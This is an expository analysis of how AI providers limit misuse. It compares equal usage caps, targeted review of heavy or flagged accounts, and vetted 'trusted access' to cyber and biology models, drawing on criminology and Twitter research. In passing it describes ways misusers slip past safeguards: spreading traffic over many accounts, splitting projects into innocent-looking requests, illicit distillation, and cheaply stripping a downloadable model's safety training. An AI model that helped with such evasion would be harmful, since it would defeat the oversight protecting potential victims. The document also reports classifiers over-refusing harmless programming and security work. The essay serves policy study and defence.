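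These percentages are not directly comparable with the 67%, which is a share of everyone's fake news. Since supersharers post 80% of the total, a limit of 50 would remove roughly 34% of all fake news, plus a little from other users, or about half as much as the suspensions. The limit would affect perhaps 6,000 people in the panel instead of 1,639, but it would only slow them down on their busiest days, while a suspension stops someone from posting at all. Fake news made up only about a sixth of the political links that supersharers posted, so suspending them would also remove a lot of ordinary news.

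Grinberg and colleagues had simulated a narrower limit of 20 political links a day. It cut fake news by 32% and affected only 1% of the content posted by people who weren't supersharers. Both studies therefore also give some support to a uniform limit, if it is high enough that most people never reach it.

Twitter was an unusually favourable setting for targeting. The posts were public, and Baribi-Bartov and colleagues could classify each link with a list of unreliable outlets. An AI provider has no such list for prompts. The researchers had also matched each account to one named voter. They acknowledge that suspended users might post from other accounts, which their estimate does not account for.

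### The "power few"

Criminologists have tried targeting. In *The power few*, Sherman (2007) gives that name to the small share of people or places that causes the most harm in any group. In Milwaukee in the late 1980s, for example, about 10% of taverns accounted for over half of all tavern violence. Sherman proposed concentrating crime-prevention experiments on these cases, because a treatment that works on them can prevent much more harm than one that works on an average offender. He called this a hypothesis and reported failures along with successes.

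In Washington, DC, police chose by coin flip which of a group of serious repeat offenders to put under covert surveillance. Those they watched were about five times as likely to be arrested as those they didn't. In Minneapolis, researchers randomly assigned extra patrols to some of 110 crime hot spots. Over the first seven months, crime rose two thirds less at those hot spots than at the others.

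Another Minneapolis experiment is closer to watching the heaviest AI users. In 1986 the police listed the 500 addresses, out of 115,000, to which they had sent the most cars, and gave 250 of them special attention. Repeat calls did not fall. Sherman, who designed the experiment, blamed a weak theory, because officers spent more time with managers and residents but nobody had worked out what they should do there to reduce crime. An AI company that reviews its busiest accounts without knowing what to look for could have the same problem.

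Sherman also criticized his own choice of addresses for putting frequency above seriousness. Someone caught shoplifting five times is very likely to offend again but very unlikely to kill anyone. He wanted criminologists to weight each crime by its severity and to select people by the total harm they were likely to cause. Under this approach, a single serious attempt to make a weapon with AI could count for more than thousands of spam messages.

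Philadelphia's probation department tried to select people this way. It had more than 50,000 cases at any one time, and just under one client in 1,000 was charged with murder each year. Richard Berk and colleagues built a model that forecast murder charges up to 52 times more accurately than random selection. Because the charges were so rare, even that accuracy would mean that only about 5 in every 100 people it flagged were later charged with murder.

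Whether 95 mistakes in 100 are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Sherman argues that many people would find it grossly unethical to punish someone longer for a crime they will never commit, but that extra therapy or health care would be a reasonable investment. Philadelphia gave its flagged clients both therapy and closer supervision, including more drug tests and evening home visits, so some may have experienced the programme as punishment. On weak evidence, an AI provider can more easily justify having a reviewer look briefly at an account than banning it.

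### Selective incapacitation

American criminologists had already argued over a harsher version of this idea. Greenwood and Abrahamse's *Selective Incapacitation* (1982) proposed longer prison terms for offenders predicted to commit many crimes, and shorter terms for the rest. It drew on a survey of 2,100 male inmates in California, Michigan and Texas. Among those who committed robberies, half reported fewer than 5 a year, while the top 10% reported more than 87. Imprisoning one of that top 10% for a year would prevent more than 87 robberies, as long as nobody else committed them instead.

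To find these people, they built a scale from seven yes-or-no questions. Four covered an earlier conviction for the same type of crime, a conviction before the age of 16, time in a juvenile institution, and more than half of the previous two years spent locked up. The other three covered recent drug use, drug use as a juvenile, and having worked less than half of the previous two years. Some of these describe a person's circumstances more than their crimes, so two people convicted of the same robbery could receive different sentences partly because one had been unemployed.

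Greenwood estimated that such a policy could cut robberies in California by 20% without adding to the prison population, a figure that *Criminal Careers and Career Criminals* repeats. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson soon published a detailed critique, in which they questioned estimating robbery rates from people already in prison. Frequent robbers have more chances to be caught, so a prison survey probably includes too many of them. The accounts that AI companies have banned may be unrepresentative in a similar way. Von Hirsch and Gottfredson also suggested that other offenders might replace those in prison, and they objected to punishing people based on mistaken predictions. *Predicting the Career Criminal* reported that no large-scale replication had yet corroborated Greenwood's proposal.

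Greenwood's later work made the prediction problem look worse. In *Selective Incapacitation Revisited*, Greenwood and Turner (1987) compared the crimes offenders admitted to with their recorded arrests and found that arrest rates alone could not accurately identify high-rate offenders, even in retrospect. One possible reason is that some people commit many crimes and are rarely caught, while others are caught nearly every time. An AI provider that counts flagged prompts has the same problem, because a skilled attacker may trigger far fewer flags than a clumsy but harmless user.

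Even when the records are accurate, a high count is partly luck. In *Selective Incapacitation Strategies Based on Estimated Crime Rates*, Chaiken and Rolph recommended correcting for this with a Bayes estimate, which combines a person's own record with the pattern in the whole group. Suppose that accounts on an AI service average one flagged prompt a month, and that their true rates vary as infectiousness does in the epidemic model, with k = 1. An account with z flags in its only month on record then has an estimated true rate of (k + z)/(k + 1). With six flags the estimate is 3.5, so the provider should expect three or four flags next month instead of six. Chaiken and Rolph found that selecting offenders by such estimates would prevent more crime at the same cost and give fewer long sentences to people with low crime rates.

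Better prediction may still achieve little if the people selected account for only a small part of the total harm. Chicago's police kept a list of people they considered high-risk, and claimed to have more than doubled its accuracy after researchers at RAND, a policy institute, criticized a 2013 pilot. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, even with this improvement and a programme that was 30% effective for people on the list, the city would prevent fewer than two murders a year, or less than 1% of the total. Sherman (2012) conceded that earlier efforts to identify the most dangerous offenders had been disappointing, but thought newer forecasting methods would do better.

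### Flags and volume as triggers in AI oversight

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest that an AI provider could restrict users who often trigger its safety monitors. Anthropic applies stricter filters to users who repeatedly break its rules. Both measures resemble the suspension of supersharers because the provider selects people by signs of harm.

The manual reviews that OpenAI suggests for users who exceed a limit are based on volume instead. A rule that triggered a review whenever an account's traffic suddenly jumped would be too. It would cost little to run and wouldn't require anyone to read prompts beforehand, but traffic can jump just as easily because a customer has launched a successful product. The Twitter and Minneapolis results suggest using volume to decide which accounts to look at, and evidence of harm to decide what to do about them.

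Outsiders struggle to check how consistently companies apply rules like these. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest 34%. Many of the policies said only that a company "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard to predict what the company will do or to check afterwards whether it followed its policy.

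## The case for the same limits on everyone

The same cap for everyone leaves little room for discretion. If the cap is 1,000 requests a week, service stops for any customer who reaches it, whether a student, a bank or a fraudster. Enforcing it only requires counting requests, whereas concentrated oversight requires someone to decide which accounts look suspicious.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all give preventing abuse as one reason for their rate limits. But none of them argues for giving everyone the same limit on the pages explaining those limits, and all three allow more to customers who use or spend more. The case for a strictly equal cap therefore has to draw on the reasons companies give for limits in general and on the weaknesses of targeting.

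### What a cap can do without knowing the user

A cap limits even accounts that the provider hasn't noticed. Suppose a fraudster wants to send 100,000 requests a week, and the provider takes six weeks to find the account. The fraudster would send 600,000 requests without a cap, but only 6,000 with a cap of 1,000 a week. To hold the total to 6,000 by detection alone, the provider would have to find the account within about ten hours. An account can never send more than the cap multiplied by the time it goes undetected, so the cap helps most where detection is slowest. However, the cap applies to each account separately, so someone who opens ten accounts gets ten times the limit.

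A provider can enforce a usage cap by counting tokens, without anyone reading them. It can therefore cap customers with zero data retention as easily as any others, whereas someone reviewing those customers' use later would have no prompts to read. A cap also doesn't require a passport or a selfie, so people who object to showing identity documents to an AI company have a reason to prefer it, although paying by card usually reveals a name anyway.

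Mistakes also do less harm when everyone has the same limits. A harmless user who reaches a cap has to wait, and generally knows for how long. When an API customer hits a monthly spending cap, Anthropic sends an error message with the date and time at which access returns. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* says that reaching a limit does not mean the company has restricted the subscriber's account. A harmless user who is banned, however, has to appeal, and the appeal may fail. Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts after appeals in the first half of 2026.

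Nobody chooses whom a cap affects, so staff cannot apply it more harshly to people they dislike. A daily limit on retweets would still have affected some groups on Twitter more than others, just as suspending the supersharers would have. But the limit would be easier to defend, because it would have restricted anyone who retweeted as much.

Real limits are less predictable than this argument suggests. Anthropic also has "ramp limits" on how fast a customer's traffic can grow. These vary by model, can change, and can block requests from a customer who is still within the published limits. Google warns that it does not guarantee its specified limits.

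### OpenAI's quotas for GPT-3

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 to a limited group of developers, who used it to build products on its language model GPT-3. Developers could not launch an application until OpenAI had reviewed it. Reviewers asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who would use it and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI thought applications were especially open to misuse if they could produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and it suggested limiting the length of inputs and outputs as one way to make them safer.

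An early version of the review form, since withdrawn, shows how OpenAI combined quotas with individual judgement. Developers stated the longest output they would allow and described their precautions. The form listed rate limits and token limits as examples. By March 2021 more than 300 applications were running on GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), the company still reviewed every one and required safety measures "such as rate limits, user verification and testing" or human involvement. One developer could therefore be given a cap while another had to verify users. Packt's *Exploring GPT-3*, a guide for developers, explains that the reviews also helped OpenAI plan for the computing power new applications would need.

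In November 2021 OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) attributes this to new safety features, including a free content filter. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives a similar reason, that the company had become more confident it could detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI had restricted everyone while it could not yet tell who was causing trouble, and relaxed the restriction as its detection improved. This fits the idea that uniform limits are most useful when detection is poor, and suggests that they may become less useful as detection gets better.

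*Lessons learned* also reports something close to a test of one uniform limit. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it at first worried most about long misleading articles, which earlier influence operations had employed people to write. A pilot study of longer texts then showed that the cap had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk. The company published no figures, and a cap on the length of each answer differs from a cap on the number of answers. But the cap failed because OpenAI had guessed wrong about what misuse would look like, and a weekly quota could fail for the same reason.

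By then OpenAI had found hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes it had not expected to be so common, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. A quota would hinder medical spam, which needs volume, but might not affect someone role-playing a fantasy, who may need only a few messages a day.

### Bing's five-turn conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft limited everyone testing the new chat feature in its search engine, Bing, to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explains that very long conversations could confuse the model, and that clearing the context after five exchanges would help prevent this. The limit therefore had little to do with misuse.

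Microsoft expected few people to mind the caps on Bing chats, because the vast majority found their answers within five exchanges and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. It promised to consider raising the caps and soon did. By 27 March, they had reached 20 exchanges per conversation and 200 per day (Huculak, 2023, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*).

A uniform limit made sense here because the fault lay in the model and could affect anyone who talked to it for long enough. Microsoft had no reason to single out particular users, and it could set the limit without first understanding the fault. A provider that discovers an unexplained weakness in a new model might also limit everyone for a few weeks. Misuse is different because most users never attempt it, however long they talk to the model.

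### Anthropic's weekly limits

In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, effective 28 August, on top of an existing limit that reset every five hours. Anthropic estimated that the weekly limits would allow 40 to 80 hours with Claude Sonnet 4, depending on the project and settings, and set a separate limit for the more expensive Claude Opus 4 (The Decoder, *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, 2025). It expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

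In *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, forum user thebestmoshe (2025) posted an email in which Anthropic gave its customers two reasons for the limits. Some people were breaking the rules by sharing accounts or reselling access, and others were running Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, day and night. Both reduced the capacity left for everyone else, and the company promised "a more equitable experience for all users".

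The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic calling round-the-clock uses of Claude "remarkable" and saying that it wanted to enable them, but that a few were very costly. One customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude. The same cap therefore restricted resellers and some of the company's most enthusiastic customers. According to VentureBeat, many developers complained that Anthropic was punishing more people for the actions of a few.

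They had a point, since Anthropic could have targeted the resellers. But it would first have had to prove which accounts were theirs, and a reseller's traffic can look much like a busy programmer's. The cap let Anthropic limit what each reseller's account consumed without having to identify it. Targeting resellers would also have done nothing about the legitimate customers, whose use was just as expensive to serve.

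### Limits in late 2026

Consumer apps now set most of their limits by subscription. OpenAI gives free ChatGPT users unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, with separate limits on files, images and voice. Google gives Gemini app subscribers between 2 and 80 times the standard allowance. Anthropic gives Max subscribers five times as much usage as subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan.

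The most powerful models have tighter limits. OpenAI estimates that Plus subscribers using ChatGPT's coding and work tools can send 5 to 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, but 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, free users have no access to the Fable models, Pro subscribers pay for all their use of them, and subscribers to Max and the larger Ultra plan can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on them. These rules reduce how much most people can use the strongest models, which might limit misuse. But the Fable models use up the allowance faster than other Claude models, and a company that only wanted to control its costs could have set the same rules.

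If customers can pay to exceed a usage limit, the limit is probably commercial rather than a safety measure, because a provider would be unlikely to sell extra use that it thought was dangerous. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes how OpenAI lets users of Codex, its programming tool, and Sora, its video generator, continue on purchased credits once they reach a limit. Cohen, an engineer at the company, presents rate limits as a way to smooth demand and share access fairly. Anthropic also lets subscribers buy credits to continue past their limits (*Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*).

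Other changes to the limits also had commercial or practical reasons. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) raised weekly limits by 50% for over three months. OpenAI brought back five-hour limits for Plus subscribers but not for its more expensive Pro plans. Android Authority reported that the aim was to stop casual users from accidentally using up their weekly allowance.

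API customers face monthly spending caps, which rise in tiers:

| Provider | Lowest standard or paid tier | Middle tier | Highest tier | How customers move up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $500 | $1,000 | $200,000 | By building a history of use |
| Google | $250 | $2,000 | $20,000 to over $100,000 | By paying $100 and waiting 3 days, then $1,000 and 30 days |
| OpenAI | Set for each organization | Set for each organization | Set for each organization | By buying credits |

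OpenAI's three paid tiers begin at total purchases of $5, $100 and $500, according to Dodo Payments' *OpenAI Billing Explained* (2026).

Anthropic cites both misuse and capacity as reasons for its tiers. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* mentions managing load and fair access. Google also stops customers on its lowest paid tier from spending more than $10 in any ten minutes, to protect them from unexpected charges. That would also slow down a thief with a stolen key, though the thief could still reach the $250 monthly limit in just over four hours.

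The limits most clearly aimed at misuse are those on newcomers, such as Anthropic's low starting limits, and on automation. OpenAI advises developers to consider reserving bulk processing and automated social media posting for customers they trust. Neither measure treats everyone alike. In their review of AI companies' safety policies, Stelling and colleagues give fine-tuning (further training of the model), filters on inputs and outputs, and usage monitoring as examples of safeguards against misuse. Their examples do not include caps.

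### Caps loose enough for real work

A cap can stop a harmful project only if the project needs more requests than legitimate work does. Suppose a fraud ring needs 5,000 requests a week to write its messages, and a software company needs 50,000 for its programming agents. Any cap that lets the company work will be at least ten times what the fraud ring needs. Twitter was an easier case, because few ordinary people retweet 50 posts a day. Businesses' use of AI has no such natural limit. A hospital, for example, may have good reasons to process a million documents.

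Even Anthropic's lowest standard limits leave a lot of room. They allow 4,000 requests and 100,000 tokens of output a minute on Claude Fable 5.2, or roughly 75,000 words, about the length of a novel. A customer who kept this up would soon reach the $500 monthly cap. But at the price Dodo Payments gives for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, $500 would buy about 40 million tokens of output. Leaving aside the cost of the prompts, that is enough for 100,000 scam emails of 400 tokens each.

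Spending caps set in dollars also loosen as prices fall. On OpenAI's old review form, a million tokens from the GPT-3 model called davinci cost about $60. A million tokens of output from GPT-5.6 Terra cost $12, so the same budget now buys five times as much text from a far more capable model. To keep a cap equally strict, a provider would have to keep lowering it, while its customers would probably be asking for more.

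A defender of caps can reply that caps don't have to stop every kind of harm to be useful. No realistic quota would prevent a single dangerous question about a virus, but mass fraud, spam and illicit distillation all require heavy use. A cap forces an operation as large as Alibaba's campaign against Claude to spread over many accounts, which takes work and may leave traces. This is a good argument for having some cap, even a high one, but not for giving a hospital and a new customer the same cap.

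If providers kept a low common cap but made exceptions for those who need more, somebody would have to judge which users deserve one, and the cap was supposed to avoid such judgements. API customers who have used at least half of their current limits can ask Anthropic for higher ones, and those who need more than the highest standard tier allows must contact its sales team. Google usually upgrades customers automatically but may refuse after a review. The heaviest users, whose limits matter most for large-scale misuse, are therefore the most likely to have individually set limits.

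### More room for those who pay more

The highest standard spending cap at Anthropic is 400 times the lowest. This would be an odd way to contain misuse, since a well-funded operation could get a far higher cap than an amateur. Under Google's published terms, customers can generally reach the highest tier once they have paid $1,000 and waited a month. A large company that wanted to copy a rival's model could easily meet both conditions.

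The objection is weaker against Anthropic, where customers cannot move up a tier by making a deposit or purchase. An attacker would need to build a history of use, which takes time and gives the provider a chance to notice something wrong. Google's waiting periods have a similar benefit, because a banned customer who returns under a new name has to start again in the lowest tier. Both companies give higher limits to customers with a record of apparently normal behaviour, so they already treat customers differently according to what they know about them.

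Tiers also weaken the argument from equal treatment. The published rules are the same for everyone, but a student on Gemini's free plan gets one eightieth of the allowance of somebody on the most expensive plan, regardless of the risk either poses. Even without tiers, charging by the token would restrain people according to what they can afford. Like a fuel tax, it would charge the same rate whatever the use, so a scammer would pay as much per token as a student doing homework, and may find it easier to pay.

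## The case for restricting capabilities and checking identity instead of counting use

Someone who needs only a few dozen answers to make a virus more dangerous would stay under any realistic cap and escape a review of the heaviest accounts. People who favour restricting capabilities therefore think volume is the wrong thing to control. They want providers to decide what a model will do and for whom, and to let everyone use it freely for everything else.

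Santiago's exemption for cars with catalytic converters similarly depended on the type of car, not on how far its owner drove. In AI, the exemption goes to a user whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.

### Filters for everyone and exemptions for a few

The provider chooses subjects in which its model could do serious damage, such as altering viruses or writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). It runs a classifier, a program that scores text for signs of those subjects, on every customer's requests. If the score is high enough, the service refuses to answer or limits what the model will do. This limit is also uniform, applying equally to a student and a bank, but it restricts subjects instead of quantities. It works on an account's first request, before the provider has any history to judge.

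Such a filter also blocks people with good reasons to ask. To fix the flaws in its own software, a security team has to look for them in much the same way an attacker would. Providers therefore offer trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from others. Blocked users can apply by proving who they are and describing their work. If the provider approves, it relaxes the filters for their accounts, usually on condition that it can keep records of what they do.

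Besides using filters, companies train the models themselves to refuse some requests. In a test reported in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI sent its models requests involving advanced attack techniques, such as combining several exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards on. Approved users in the lower tier receive the same model without the external filters, and in that form it completed 2.0%, because it still refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers only in the higher tier, completed 95.0%. A customer approved for the higher tier could therefore get about sixty times as many of these requests completed as an ordinary customer, though the test measured only whether the models would respond, not how good their answers were.

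### Who can get the cyber models

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale, with safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas, while Claude Mythos 5.2 goes only to vetted customers. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference to ordinary users there. The safeguards hinder security work more: *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work, and that Anthropic is still trying to stop them from blocking harmless programming.

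Anthropic first released Mythos to a group it had picked itself, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and 9to5Mac (2026) reported that it expanded in June to around 200 organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic selected users by how much they had to protect rather than by how many requests they sent.

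Other customers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program or to Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. Both have tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals on paid plans | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks and writing exploits |
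| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations that test systems such as power grids | The most dangerous techniques |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations, and adults on eligible paid plans | Fewer refusals from some general models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Specialized cyber models, and fewer refusals from the strongest general ones |

The checks get stricter with each tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires an individual applying for Defense Access to pass the company's usual identity check and describe the work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access and has no recognized accreditation must have been registered for at least a year. It also needs two testers with professional certificates and recent evidence of client work. These reviews are supposed to take two weeks but currently take longer because of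 high demand. Anthropic and the US government review applications for Specialized Access together. An organization can give Red Team Access to at most 75 people and Specialized Access to at most 25.

OpenAI requires individuals to protect their accounts with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone does not give access. Approval for Daybreak Red does not automatically include OpenAI's newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope a researcher sets, which might limit the damage if the vetting fails.

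Both programmes also address the problem of strangers sharing one account. OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from passing access on to their own customers. It makes exceptions for partners such as IBM and CrowdStrike, which can build the models into security products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Anthropic requires separate approval for each service a security firm offers, and does not yet accept products that let the firm's customers prompt the model directly.

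It is hard to tell how many people have this access, because neither company's description of its programme gives the number it has approved. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned in April 2026 to extend the access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

### Biology, where the same text can come from a friend or an enemy

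OpenAI has two programmes for biologists. One relaxes the safeguards on its general models for vetted organizations. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show that their research fits their institution's mission and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. The other provides GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model for the life sciences. It was at first limited to US companies, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says eligible organizations worldwide have been able to get it since September. A separate plan for university laboratories is open only to US universities, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, which includes access to Mythos.

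The fullest argument for trusted user programmes is in Anthropic's September 2026 collection of misuse cases. A skilled actor can disguise work on a biological weapon as medicine, so those who openly talk of doing harm are mostly amateurs. Anthropic's classifiers reliably blocked the subjects they were designed to block, and one researcher working on bird flu was limited to its weakest models. But Anthropic concluded that when technical work could serve either medicine or weapons, no classifier can both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It now considers trusted user programmes the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities.

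Vetting users can let a provider answer more legitimate requests at the same risk, because it adds information that the text of a request doesn't contain. Suppose a provider receives 1,000 requests on some branch of virology, 990 from legitimate scientists and 10 from a weapons programme, and the two kinds look alike. A classifier that blocks 90% of such text lets through 99 legitimate requests and 1 harmful one. If the provider instead answers only vetted users on this subject, and its vetting approves 80% of the legitimate scientists and 10% of the others, it answers 792 legitimate requests, eight times as many, and still only 1 harmful one. If the vetting approved 80% of both groups, however, the provider would answer 8 harmful requests.

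This approach depends on how well the vetting works, and asking people about their intentions may not reveal much. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a researcher could pass an identity check and honestly describe the work as peaceful. This is a reason to examine the institution as well as the individual. Anthropic wants providers to do both and to keep records of what approved users do.

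Anthropic's cases offer some support for restricting access. Only one, which concerned illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models, and the company had seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. But few customers had Mythos, and only for part of the period, so there was less opportunity to misuse it. The cases also include serious attacks carried out with Claude models that anyone could buy.

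### From single programmes to a general rule

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose access restrictions as a general defence against misuse. A provider would reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted groups of users and particular uses, and would check customers somewhat as banks do. Banks establish who a customer is before opening an account and ask more questions if the customer's business looks risky. AI providers could borrow much of that procedure, but they would need expertise that banks don't, for example to judge whether a virology project is legitimate.

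*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) sorts all AI systems into three tiers. Tier 1, for learning, contains systems with deliberately limited capabilities that anyone may download or use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that tighten as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 contains the frontier systems, which only vetted organizations may use, for approved purposes and with full records.

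They rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides:

tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)

A tutoring system might rate 1 for its field and purpose and 2 for capability. If it could also act for long periods without supervision, it would rate 3 for autonomy and fall in Tier 3. A developer therefore could not avoid the rules by calling a powerful system educational.

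This rule is much stricter than current practice. Anthropic lets anyone on a suitable plan use Fable 5.2 for most subjects and blocks the rest. Under Toh and Jain's model, nobody could use a system that capable without approval, even to write letters. The maximum rule spares developers from having to predict which requests will be dangerous, but it is less precise than filtering by subject.

### Dangers missing from the list

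A filter needs a list of dangerous subjects, which someone has to write before the harm occurs. Anthropic designed its biological classifier to stop novices from obtaining known weapons. When researchers used Claude to redesign toxins into new compounds, the classifier let most of the work through, as intended. The company recently added classifiers for powerful explosives and for weapons development, a field in which it had investigated six operations. OpenAI made a comparable mistake with GPT-3 when it prepared for long misleading articles but found other kinds of misuse.

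Defenders of filters can reply that the list can be broad because trusted access gives legitimate users a way around it. Anthropic took this approach with Fable 5, restricting a wide range of research questions that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes because it could no longer rule out that its models would help with dangerous biology. Toh and Jain would rely mainly on tests of dangerous capabilities to separate Tier 2 from Tier 3, which at least lets a regulator look for problems before release.

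But a broad list of restricted capabilities burdens everyone who hasn't applied for access or doesn't qualify. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. According to Axios, many cyber defenders have faced high refusal rates from the leading models.

### Harm built from ordinary requests

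Some harmful projects don't involve a forbidden subject. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes for a scheme to evade European trade controls. Anthropic found that each request looked mundane by itself. The Chinese studio behind the fake dating profiles generated about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Its instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception. Flirting would not be on a sensible list of dangerous subjects, and in this case the number of messages would have been a better clue than their content, although the studio spread its traffic over many accounts.

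Illicit distillation is a bigger problem for this position because it can undo the restrictions. The campaigns Anthropic found mostly collected answers on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, which any customer may request. But Anthropic found in its own research that a model trained on such answers can gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the answers contain little about those subjects. The new model also doesn't come with the original's safeguards. A rival could therefore obtain some of the capabilities that trusted access withholds by sending a very large number of permitted requests. To guard against this, a provider needs to monitor the volume of use, among other things.

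Providers can respond by looking at whole accounts. Anthropic requires most customers using Mythos to let it keep their data for 30 days, and it investigates patterns across conversations. That can expose a project that someone has split into innocent-looking pieces. Reviewing accounts this way is also a form of concentrated oversight, so checking identity and subject matter can't fully replace monitoring suspicious users.

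### The provider as judge

Trusted access gives a company the power to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist or security researcher. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access to its cyber programme at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's biology terms are broader: it can suspend access whenever it thinks this necessary for safety or for its business. When OpenAI reviews cyber applicants, it considers their identity, the risks and their ability to strengthen the wider security field. The last criterion may favour well-known firms over beginners. Some people will lack the documents to apply, while others may get in with a borrowed or stolen identity.

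O'Shei (2026) objects in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetting helps companies that can afford expensive contracts and leaves out the independent programmers who maintain open-source software. Those companies often depend on that software, so a flaw in it can harm them too.

The providers have partly answered this objection. Open-source maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access as individuals, and Anthropic (2026) has launched a free service that regularly scans open-source projects for flaws. OpenAI says frontier defensive capabilities "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few", and it accepts individuals into Daybreak Blue. But individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's two higher tiers, so the most powerful tools are available only to organizations.

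Toh and Jain recommend that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, rather than companies, certify each system's tier and set the conditions for using it. A customer refused by one company would then at least face public criteria. However, a government may refuse access for reasons unrelated to misuse. The United States has placed export controls on Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organizations only after the government approved.

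### How long restricted access can keep a lead

Checking customers achieves less if they can get the same help elsewhere. When Claude would refuse a biology request, one platform serving virologists sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, using less than $200 of computing. They conclude that developers should not release frontier systems for download, but a provider that follows this advice cannot make its competitors do the same. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI expects frontier cyber capabilities to spread soon beyond a few American companies.

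Supporters of trusted access can accept this and argue that even a temporary lead gives the people who protect important software valuable time to repair it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its first 50 or so partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws within about a month. By then, the main difficulty had become checking, reporting and fixing the flaws, which partners could not do fast enough. In October, Anthropic said that the programme had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

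## When a skewed distribution favours targeting: the arithmetic

How much harm a restriction prevents depends on how use and harm are distributed across users. In a simple model, each user has a volume v, the number of requests they send in a month, and an average harm per request h, so the harm they do in a month is v × h. A student who sends 300 harmless requests does no harm, while a fraudster who sends the same number of requests that cost victims an average of 50 cents each does $150 worth.

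*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) also separates the amount of use from the harm per use. In its case study of chatbots and self-harm, total estimated harm rose, but use rose much faster, so harm per use fell. Similarly, a customer with more incidents than another may be no more dangerous per request.

The calculations below assume that nobody gets around a restriction by opening another account. They also assume that a user who loses a tenth of their requests does a tenth less harm.

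### Four policies compared

A common model for very unequal quantities such as wealth is the Pareto distribution. In this model, the share of users who send more than x requests is (m/x)^a, where m is the smallest volume and a is the tail exponent. The smaller a is, the more of the total comes from the heaviest users. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, derive the share of the total that comes from the top fraction p of users:

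top share = p^(1 − 1/a)

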